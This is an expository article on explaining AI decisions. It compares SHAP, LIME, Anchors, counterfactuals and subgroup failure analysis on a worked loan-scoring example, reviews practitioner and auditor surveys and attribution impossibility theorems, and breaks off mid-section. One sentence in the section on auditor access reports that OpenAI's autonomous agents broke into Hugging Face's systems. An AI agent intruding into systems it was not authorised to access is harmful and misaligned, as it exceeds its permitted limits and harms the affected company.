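# What makes an AI explanation useful to practitioners and auditors: attribution, counterfactual and subgroup methods compared

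## Who needs an explanation of a model, and three ways to give one

An explanation of an AI model is a statement, produced by a specified method, about why the model gave a certain output or how it behaves more generally. Demand for explanations grew along with machine learning. A programmer who writes a lending rule by hand can point to the line that rejected an applicant. But a model that learned its rule from past loans may consist of several hundred decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and the people who trained it cannot simply read the reason for a rejection from them. The research field that studies this problem is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning.

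People who build or check models often use three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input, different in a few features, for which the model would decide differently. Subgroup failure analysis finds describable groups of cases on which a model does worse than on average. The users of these explanations include practitioners, who build, test, deploy or work with a model and can act on what they learn about it, and auditors, who check a model against a claim, a standard or a law, from inside or outside the organisation.

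A very small model is enough to show how the three kinds work and where they part. Suppose a lender records two facts about each applicant, income and savings, each either high (1) or low (0), and computes

score = 0.2 + 0.3·income + 0.1·savings + 0.3·income·savings

The lender approves applicants who score 0.6 or more. The last term is an interaction, a bonus that only applicants with both high income and high savings receive. The score is 0.2 when both features are low, 0.3 when only savings are high, 0.5 when only income is high, and 0.9 when both are high. An applicant with high income and low savings therefore scores 0.5, and the lender denies the loan.

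### Five readers of one refusal

Calling a model interpretable makes little sense without saying for whom, as Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?*, using a loan application as one of their examples. They distinguished six roles: the creators of the system, the operators who use it, the executors who make the decisions, the subjects of those decisions, the people whose data trained the model, and the examiners who investigate it. A slightly different grouping into five readers is more useful for comparing explanations. It merges operators with executors, splits examiners by whether they work for the lender, and leaves out the past borrowers whose data trained the model, since their questions are mostly about how that data is used.

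The developer who built the loan model wants to know whether it works for good reasons, and what to repair if it does not. The operator, here a loan officer, wants to know whether to accept or override a particular refusal. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classifies developers as having high technical and low domain knowledge, and operators such as doctors and bankers as having the reverse. An explanation in terms of tree depth is therefore no use to a banker, and an engineer may not follow one in terms of cash flow.

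An internal auditor works for the lender and checks whether the model complies with the lender's policy and the law, preferably before a regulator checks. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against a predefined standard. They note that outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. An external auditor may be a regulator, an audit firm, a researcher or a civil society group, and wants evidence strong enough to confirm or refute someone else's claim about the model.

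*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI components work together in larger systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor. External auditors often get little access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices.

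The fifth reader is the applicant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation could do for applicants: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time. The applicant's interests can clash with the lender's. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it.

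A working system usually has several of these readers at once. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model with 87 input features that screens about 4.2 million transactions a day and automatically blocks suspicious ones. Analysts who review the flagged transactions need feature-level explanations so that they can quickly override wrong blocks. Compliance officers need tamper-evident logs so that they can, months later, reconstruct the reasoning behind any block, and a feature display helps them only if someone also stores it.

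### Five criteria for a useful explanation

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation's content agrees with the model's behaviour. For the refused applicant, "your savings were too low" is faithful and "your income was too low" is not, even though it may sound natural coming from a bank. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation's power to convince people *plausibility*. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking displays and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, for instance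 when a judge reads one beside a prediction of reoffending. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simpler than its model loses information, and a critic can always find some input on which the two disagree. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

Tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant with both is given the explanation "bankruptcy". One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same. The explanation does well on this test because bankruptcy alone leads to refusal. Another common test, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the output changes. Here the explanation does badly,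 because the default still leads to refusal. A third measure, infidelity, compares the score changes that an attribution predicts with those that occur. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They see the measures as different ways of specifying what the word "faithful" leaves partly open, so the choice among them has to be justified by the setting, such as the notice of reasons that a US lender owes a refused applicant. An auditor who reports that an explanation is faithful therefore has to name the test used.

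*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when something else changes slightly. That something can be the run (the same method on the same case, with a new random seed), the input, the model or the data, and the term means little unless one specifies which. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found the terms inconsistent, with one paper writing "robustness" where another writes "stability" or even "fidelity". Their own definition concerns small changes of the input. This kind of stability matters because people who have read the explanation for one applicant tend to assume that it holds for a similar applicant too. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation good, since a method that returned "income" for every case would be perfectly stable. And when the model's score differs sharply between two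 similar applicants, a faithful explanation has to differ as well.

*Actionability* is whether the recipient can do something effective with the explanation. A developer can repair the model, and a loan officer can override its decision. An applicant can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means taking steps that lead to a different decision later, such as building up savings. Contestability means being able to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed, for example because the lender recorded the savings incorrectly. What makes an explanation effective also depends on its use. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of changes with no false entries, because acting on one wastes time and money without changing the decision. The scientist can weed out false entries, so a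 missing entry is a bigger problem than a false one.

*Power to reveal failures* is the chance that a reader of the explanation discovers a fault that ordinary testing missed. The example that did most to raise hopes comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose paper *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced the attribution method LIME. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Ordinary testing missed it because the held-out posts had the same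 headers. This is only one case, and any English speaker can see that the words are irrelevant, whereas a feature that deserves suspicion in a lending model may look legitimate.

The last criterion, *checkability by a third party*, is whether someone who did not produce the explanation can confirm it. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner looks at past decisions, so the system must either store its explanations with its outputs or be able to regenerate them exactly. The second option becomes burdensome when a model keeps updating, because someone must preserve every version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a similar standard for audits of the most advanced AI companies: other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

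Access alone does not satisfy this criterion. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes getting internal information about a model from having evidence that an audit report can cite and a reader can check. It also tests for reports that rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. Verma and colleagues separate auditability from explainability. They consider a system auditable if an independent party can evaluate it systematically using documentation, traceable data and logs, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs. On this view, explanations contribute to an audit but cannot replace the records.

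### Feature attribution: dividing up a score

The most common software for attribution is SHAP, and *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes such methods as still widely adopted for debugging and for inspecting models after training. SHAP is based on a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group of cooperating players according to what each one adds. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley vector* entry gives the formula in that form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaces the players with features and the gains with the model's output.

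Let F be the set of all features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the other features vary as they do in the reference data, the cases against which the attribution compares this applicant. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is the change in the average score when feature i joins the features already in S. The factorials count the orders in which features can join, so φᵢ is the average change over all orders.

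For the loan model, take reference data with equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant. Four averages are enough:

- With no feature fixed, v = (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.475.
- With high income fixed, v = (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7.
- With low savings fixed, v = (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35.
- With both fixed, v = 0.5, the applicant's own score.

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Adding income first raises the average by 0.225, from 0.475 to 0.7. Adding it after savings raises the average by 0.15, from 0.35 to 0.5. Income's attribution is therefore (0.225 + 0.15) / 2 = +0.1875. Savings lowers the average by 0.125 when added first and by 0.2 when added second, so its attribution is −0.1625. The two attributions sum to 0.025, the difference between the reference average of 0.475 and the applicant's 0.5.

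Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy, and it is one of three properties they require. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. They show that among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the formula over a rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to take given the known ones, and then often treat the features as independent to make the computation easier. In the loan example, both calculations give the same result because the reference data combine income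 and savings evenly. Among real borrowers, people with high incomes tend to have savings, so the results differ. A different set of reference cases would also give the same applicant different numbers.

Models with many features require further approximations because they have too many feature subsets to evaluate. Two features have four subsets, but the 87 features in the fraud-detection model have about 1.5 × 10²⁶, so software for models of that size must sample subsets or exploit the model's structure.

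LIME takes another route to a set of feature weights. It generates altered versions of the case, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, that counts the versions closest to the original most heavily. In symbols it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z runs over the altered cases, π(z) is larger the closer z lies to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Suppose we fit a straight-line formula to all four kinds of applicant, with no penalty, and halve the weight for each feature in which a case differs from the refused applicant. The result is

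g = 0.133 + 0.4·income + 0.3·savings

LIME's coefficient for savings is positive here and SHAP's number was negative, but both are right. LIME's coefficient is a slope, so higher savings would raise the score. SHAP's number is a contribution, and this applicant's low savings pulled the score below the reference average. A reader who confuses the two gets the sign wrong. The fitted formula also gives the applicant 0.533 instead of 0.5, a small breach of local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee trace this kind of error to LIME's weights, which its users choose by judgement. They derive weights with which the same sort of regression yields Shapley values, a version known as Kernel SHAP.

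LIME's inventors found another weakness in it, which is that the reader cannot tell which other cases a set of local weights covers. The word "not", for example, may push a sentiment model towards "positive" in one sentence ("not bad") and towards "negative" in the next ("not good"). *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with an if-then rule. A rule is an anchor for a case if the model gives the same output in at least a share τ of the altered cases that satisfy the rule, with τ set at 0.95 in the paper's examples. That share is the rule's precision. Among rules that qualify, the method looks for the one with the largest coverage, the share of all cases to which it applies. For the refused applicant, the anchor is "if savings are low, deny". Its precision is 100%, because low savings lead to refusal at either income level, and it covers half of the four combinations.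 "If income is high, deny" fails because it is right for only one of the two applicants it covers. On data from the lending site Lending Club, one of the rules the method gives is that a FICO credit score of 649 or less leads the model to predict a bad loan.

### Counterfactual explanation: the closest change

Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanation with an example much like the one here: an applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get a loan, and would have got it with £45,000. They took the idea from philosophers' work on knowledge, in which a fact counts as a reason for a belief if the belief would go away without it. Finding such a statement is a closest-change problem. For the loan model it reads

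minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ with score(x′) ≥ 0.6

where x is the applicant as recorded, x′ an altered version, and d a measure of distance. Of the three possible alterations, lowering income gives 0.2, and swapping both features gives 0.3. Only high savings with unchanged income gets over the line, at 0.9. The explanation is then: "You did not get the loan because your savings were low. With high savings and the same income, you would have got it."

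Real inputs have too many possible values to list, so Wachter and colleagues turn the problem into one that standard optimisation software can solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, and λ sets how heavily missing it is penalised. The software solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it usually varies. A given change therefore adds less to d when the feature varies widely. This choice of d also favours solutions that alter few features, which people find easier to follow.

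The choice of distance has large effects. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. When they used plain squared distance and limited race to the two values in the data, the answers included an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grades cover a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a small distance. Dividing each feature by its spread returned the grades to a normal range.

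In the same experiment, the nearest change for Black students included a change of race, which shows that the network's output for them depended on race. A counterfactual can therefore provide evidence about discrimination, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to alter the outcome. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This also helps with recourse, since the closest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter. Even "save more" only describes a change to the model's input. The calculation does not cover whether the applicant can save more, or what else in their finances would change in the process.

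### Subgroup failure analysis: where the errors are

Attribution and counterfactuals both start from a single decision. For finding systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues themselves thought large-scale statistics a better tool than explanations of individual decisions. Subgroup failure analysis is a statistic of that kind. For a group g of past cases with known outcomes, let err(g) be the share that the model got wrong. The gap is

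gap(g) = err(g) − err(all)

Suppose the lender reviews 1,000 past cases, 100 of them from self-employed applicants. The model makes 26 errors in those 100 cases (26%) and 72 in the other 900 (8%), so its overall error rate is 9.8%. A developer who looks only at the overall rate would miss that the rate for the self-employed is 16.2 percentage points higher, and that they account for more than a quarter of the errors but only a tenth of the cases. With 100 cases the estimate is rough (a 95% interval runs from about 17% to 35%), but chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large, provided the lender had this group in mind beforehand. If an algorithm has searched through thousands of candidate groups, some will have high error rates by chance.

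Subgroup analysis has the advantage that it can find errors linked to characteristics the model doesn't use. The loan model's errors cluster by employment status, which is not an input, so no attribution or counterfactual for that model could include it. But subgroup analysis requires data that lenders may not have. They need a record of the characteristic that defines the group and the correct answer for each case. Correct answers are hard to get in lending because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

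### Three questions

The table sets the outputs side by side. LIME and Anchors appear as variants of the attempt to explain a single output.

| Method | Question | Result for the loan model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | What moved this score away from the reference average? | Income +0.1875, savings −0.1625 | Model outputs for many altered inputs; reference data |
| LIME | How does the score respond to features near this case? | Slopes of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for savings | Model outputs for altered inputs; a choice of weights |
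| Anchors | What is enough to fix this decision? | Low savings | Model outputs for altered inputs; a precision threshold |
| Counterfactual | What nearby change would reverse this decision? | High savings, for a score of 0.9 | Model outputs for altered inputs; a measure of distance |
| Subgroup analysis | For whom does the model err most? | Self-employed: 26% errors against 9.8% overall | Past cases with known outcomes; group descriptions |

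The loan model shows what goes wrong when someone uses one of these results to answer a question meant for another. SHAP's two numbers add up to a positive total for a person whom the lender refused, because they measure the distance from the average score of 0.475, not from the approval threshold of 0.6. The −0.1625 for savings also doesn't show what the applicant would achieve by saving more. High savings would add 0.4 to the score, but SHAP's number for savings would rise by only 0.325, to +0.1625. The remaining 0.075 would be added to the number for income, even though income hasn't changed, because the formula has a bonus for having both. The error rate among the self-employed doesn't show whether this particular refusal was a mistake.

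Dhar and colleagues similarly assign attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to operators, auditors and affected people. They reasoned from each group's goals and used an imagined case as an illustration, so their assignments are a hypothesis about what each group can use.

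## What practitioners and auditors say they need

For a long time, few researchers asked people which explanations they could use. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) cites 2020 work by Bhatt and colleagues as a notable exception. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for making decisions about explainability, so only people with a background in machine learning could understand the methods. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) still noted a shortage of such studies.

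### Developers: convenient methods, uncertain checks

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Position*. They asked people with direct experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34, of whom 70.6% were academics. Six people worked in industry and one for a standards organisation, and the breakdown has no category for auditors.

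Feature attribution was used by 70.6% of respondents and counterfactual explanations by 26.5%. The survey's list of methods didn't include subgroup failure analysis, so it can't show how many respondents also broke down their errors by group. The 24 people who used attribution named 16 different techniques. When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% of respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. SHAP and LIME answer different questions, and they gave savings opposite signs for the refused loan applicant, so a developer who picks whichever is easier to install may get a different explanation than the other method would have given.

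Many respondents (44.1%) then did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. The most common check, also used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model, since a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to disagree with the expert. About a third (35.3%) used a quantitative measure, 11.8% ran a user study, and 23.5% did not check at all. Most of those who did not check assumed that the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which interviewed practitioners and academics who work on language software, also lists judging the quality of explanations among the practitioners' main difficulties.

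Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% still said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. At least seven of these 26 people must also be among the 15 who did not know how to check an explanation. Explanations may well have helped them, but a developer who misread an attribution and repaired the wrong feature could have given the same answer. The survey measures demand and habits, so it can't show that the explanations worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. They add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part in the survey.

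Only three respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to increase trust and 52.9% to debug a model. Most respondents were academics, so the low figure for compliance is weak evidence about demand in banks or hospitals.

Researchers have produced many more explanation methods than tests of those methods with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The main contribution of 77% of the papers was a new method, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. These percentages are approximate, because a hand check of 25 of the model's answers agreed with only 22. The share with user studies was higher, at about one in five, among papers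 from two conferences on computer vision and language. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports the far lower figure in its title. Part of the difference may be that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted any paper that claimed a user study and looked only at selective conferences.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter in real work, and they propose a checklist for future papers. But the survey had no question about why people had skipped them, and the figures would be the same if people were just unfamiliar with the metrics.

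### How the criteria shift with the task

Developers who want better checks also need to decide what to check for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate, on a five-point scale, how important 12 criteria are for different uses of an explanation. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan evaluation or medical diagnosis. The table gives the average ratings of eight of the criteria for three of the uses.

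| Criterion | Debugging and improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability (across similar inputs) | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Open about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
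| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |

Faithfulness ranks at or near the top for all three uses. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, varies the most. It ranks third of the 12 criteria for auditing and last for supporting a decision. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone facing a single decision mainly needs to know how certain the prediction is. A counterfactual describes one way to change one decision, so on these ratings it would suit a loan officer better than an auditor, although Dhar and colleagues had assigned it to both.

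The ratings did not differ significantly between applications. That might mean the task matters more than the industry, but with about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Liao and colleagues also gave an investment scenario to 32 crowd workers with investment experience, who likewise put faithfulness first for auditing.

Neither survey included auditors. Of the 35 experts, 32 were researchers and three were data scientists, so the auditing column shows what people who study explanations think an auditor would want. The 12 criteria also came from the research literature, and none concerns whether a third party can check the explanation. Liao and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that opinions may not match what people do with real explanations.

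### Auditors: access, records and groups

When researchers interview AI auditors, the auditors spend much of the time discussing how to get access to the model and its data. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools at companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits. They describe their work as following earlier studies, including one by Holstein and colleagues (2019) on the difficulties faced by people who check their own companies' systems for fairness. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 private-sector auditors in 2022 from 23 organisations in seven countries. Of those organisations, 18 audited other firms. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 16 auditors and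 other experts about a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

These interviewers asked auditors about tools, methods and obstacles, but not which they preferred among attribution, counterfactuals and subgroup analysis. Any preference has to be inferred from what auditors do and complain about.

Schiff and colleagues' interviewees complained most often about unclear regulation and a lack of proven best practices. Access to data was among the difficulties Ojewale and colleagues heard about most often. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one civil society auditor told them, adding that companies tend to admit only people who will say nice things about the technology. Developers have little reason to raise this problem because they usually have access to the model. In New York, the law requires employers to commission audits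 of hiring tools, but the vendor that built the tool may hold the data and has no such obligation. Auditors there said that vendors resisted handing over data and that non-disclosure agreements blocked their work. The ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly said that outside auditors see proprietary models only if the company agrees.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* suggests that insiders' easier access may explain why developers and managers play such a large part in audits of integrated AI systems. Some external auditors distrust access that the company controls. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be a trap because the company decides what to show, and that auditors should examine a model's outputs because those are what affect people.

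Auditors also need access to people. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors often couldn't reach the employees who could answer their questions, or couldn't reach them in time. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which a range of stakeholders saw a benefit in talking to the development team and to practitioners they trusted. An attribution might show that a lending model relies heavily on postcode, but someone still has to explain why the team included postcode and which alternatives it rejected.

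Auditors also ask for records. Schiff and colleagues interviewed auditors who found that many of the firms they audited had no inventory of their models, could not trace their data and had not written down why they had made particular modelling decisions. One auditor said that nobody could locate the data or the people who had decided on the trade-offs. Ojewale and colleagues heard that companies often left out, or only partly disclosed, how they had sampled their data, where it came from and which version of the model was in use. An interviewee at a large technology company worried about publishing an evaluation of one version while outsiders analysed another. Version mismatches also affect explanations, because an attribution that is faithful to last month's model can be useless to an auditor investigating a decision made by this month's model.

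Auditors also compare groups. Tests for unequal outcomes between groups were the most common model checks that Schiff and colleagues' interviewees described. The New York law requires one such measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a hiring tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. Calculating it requires only the decisions and each person's group, while subgroup failure analysis also requires the correct answers. The impact ratio is therefore easier to calculate, but it can't show whether the tool made more mistakes about women than about men.

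Auditors often lack even the group labels they need to test for bias, whereas a developer can debug a model without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity. *Auditing Work* reports that some auditors guessed ethnicity and gender from names, although the New York rules forbid it. One client with no gender data assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female. Auditors also usually decide which groups to protect before they look at the data, but the New York test uses whichever group did best as the reference. One auditor said that this threw the test's statistical validity "out the window". The same auditor pointed out that the city's guidance contained almost nothing about sampling, so a dishonest auditor could pick the rows that gave the best results.

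Schiff and colleagues found that audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and some of the firms in their study sold software for assessing all three. But the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had doubts about the available tools. One, at a start-up, was not convinced that some of the methods were valid. A government auditor objected that however much testers alter inputs, they can still end up with combinations of features that no real user has. The objection was to audit tools in general, but it also applies to SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, which all work by altering inputs. SHAP was nonetheless the most popular tool for analysing model performance that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub.

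Reactions were also mixed in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), in which experts judged explanations against the needs of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One participant thought SHAP's output made the model understandable. Others called it "uninformative" or too difficult, and two thought it might mislead. Some still considered it partly suitable for contesting a decision, because a customer could use it to see where to inquire further, even without understanding it.

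*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) treats acting on a finished audit as a separate problem. It gave finished audit records to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce, and examined what more they needed to know before they would act on a finding. One of Schiff and colleagues' interviewees said that success starts when the client carries out the auditor's recommendations, though others counted a completed report as a success. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, more than 65% said that they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Liao and colleagues' experts placed actionability eighth of the 12 criteria for auditing, but working auditors might well have placed it higher. The experts were rating whether an explanation helps its reader decide what to do next, which is narrower than whether a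 company then does it.

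## What can be proved about explaining a single decision

Many of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed did not know how to check an explanation. Part of that checking can be done in advance, because several proofs show what a reader can learn from a method about one decision, even when the software computes everything exactly and the lender hides nothing.

### One refusal, four references

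The refused loan applicant has high income, low savings and a score of 0.5. With evenly mixed reference data, SHAP attributed +0.1875 to income and −0.1625 to savings. These attributions change if the only reference is an approved applicant with high income, high savings and a score of 0.9, even though the model and the refused applicant stay the same. Replacing the approved applicant's income with the refused applicant's changes nothing, because both are high. Replacing the savings lowers the score to 0.5. The order of the replacements makes no difference, so SHAP now attributes 0 to income and −0.4 to savings.

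The same calculation works for each of the four kinds of applicant:

| Reference case | Its score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low savings | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Low income, high savings | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| High income, low savings | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| High income, high savings | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average of the four | 0.475 | +0.1875 | −0.1625 |

The original numbers are the averages of the four rows. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses this kind of breakdown to interpret Shapley values. An attribution with a single reference explains the difference between two predictions, while an attribution with a group of references averages many such differences. In the first row, savings gets zero, although it is the only feature that could reverse the refusal.

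The numbers depend on both the reference data and how the software fills in a missing feature. Suppose that of 100 past borrowers, 40 have high income and high savings, 40 have neither, 10 have only high income, and 10 have only high savings. If the software fills in missing savings from all borrowers, income gets +0.165 and savings −0.185. If it uses only borrowers with the same income, the values are +0.27 and −0.29. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only one with their three properties, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that one prediction can still have many Shapley values, depending on how a method uses the model, the training data and the context.

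### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. An applicant may want to know whether more savings would help, and a developer may want to know whether the model reacts to a feature it should ignore. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models people cannot reliably answer such questions using SHAP.

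Their theorem covers every attribution method that has both completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, the exact sum that Lundberg and Lee require. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

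The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some reference data lie outside the range the question concerns. Second, the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple bent line elsewhere, which is true of moderate-sized neural networks.

Now consider any rule for reading an attribution, such as "if the number is positive, raising the feature raises the score". Its sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour in question, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

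specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, savings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reference data are spread evenly over that scale. If an applicant with savings of 0.8 scores 0.7, SHAP's attribution to savings is 0.7 minus the average score over the reference data. Two such models can both give this applicant 0.7 even though, between savings of 0.7 and 0.9, one model's score rises with savings and the other's falls. A designer can bring both averages to 0.5 by changing only the scores for savings below 0.7. Both models then give savings an attribution of +0.2, so nobody can tell from that number alone whether the score rises or falls with savings near 0.8.

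This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. They calculated that, for a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient and certain reference data, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved features up and down by a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the response.

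SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the model's slope at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include tree ensembles, so they provide little evidence of how often SHAP misleads a lender who uses one.

The test is relevant to SHAP, even though it tests for a slope and SHAP measures a contribution, because people read attributions as if they were slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that, for flexible models, no other way of reading the attributions can fix this problem.

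Their remedy is to query the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough random queries near the case will find any sizeable effect. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as the feature does, and a developer wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five queries have about a 92% chance of finding such an effect. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

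### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns one family of methods and particular questions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a much weaker requirement, that an explanation give its reader some information about the model's other predictions.

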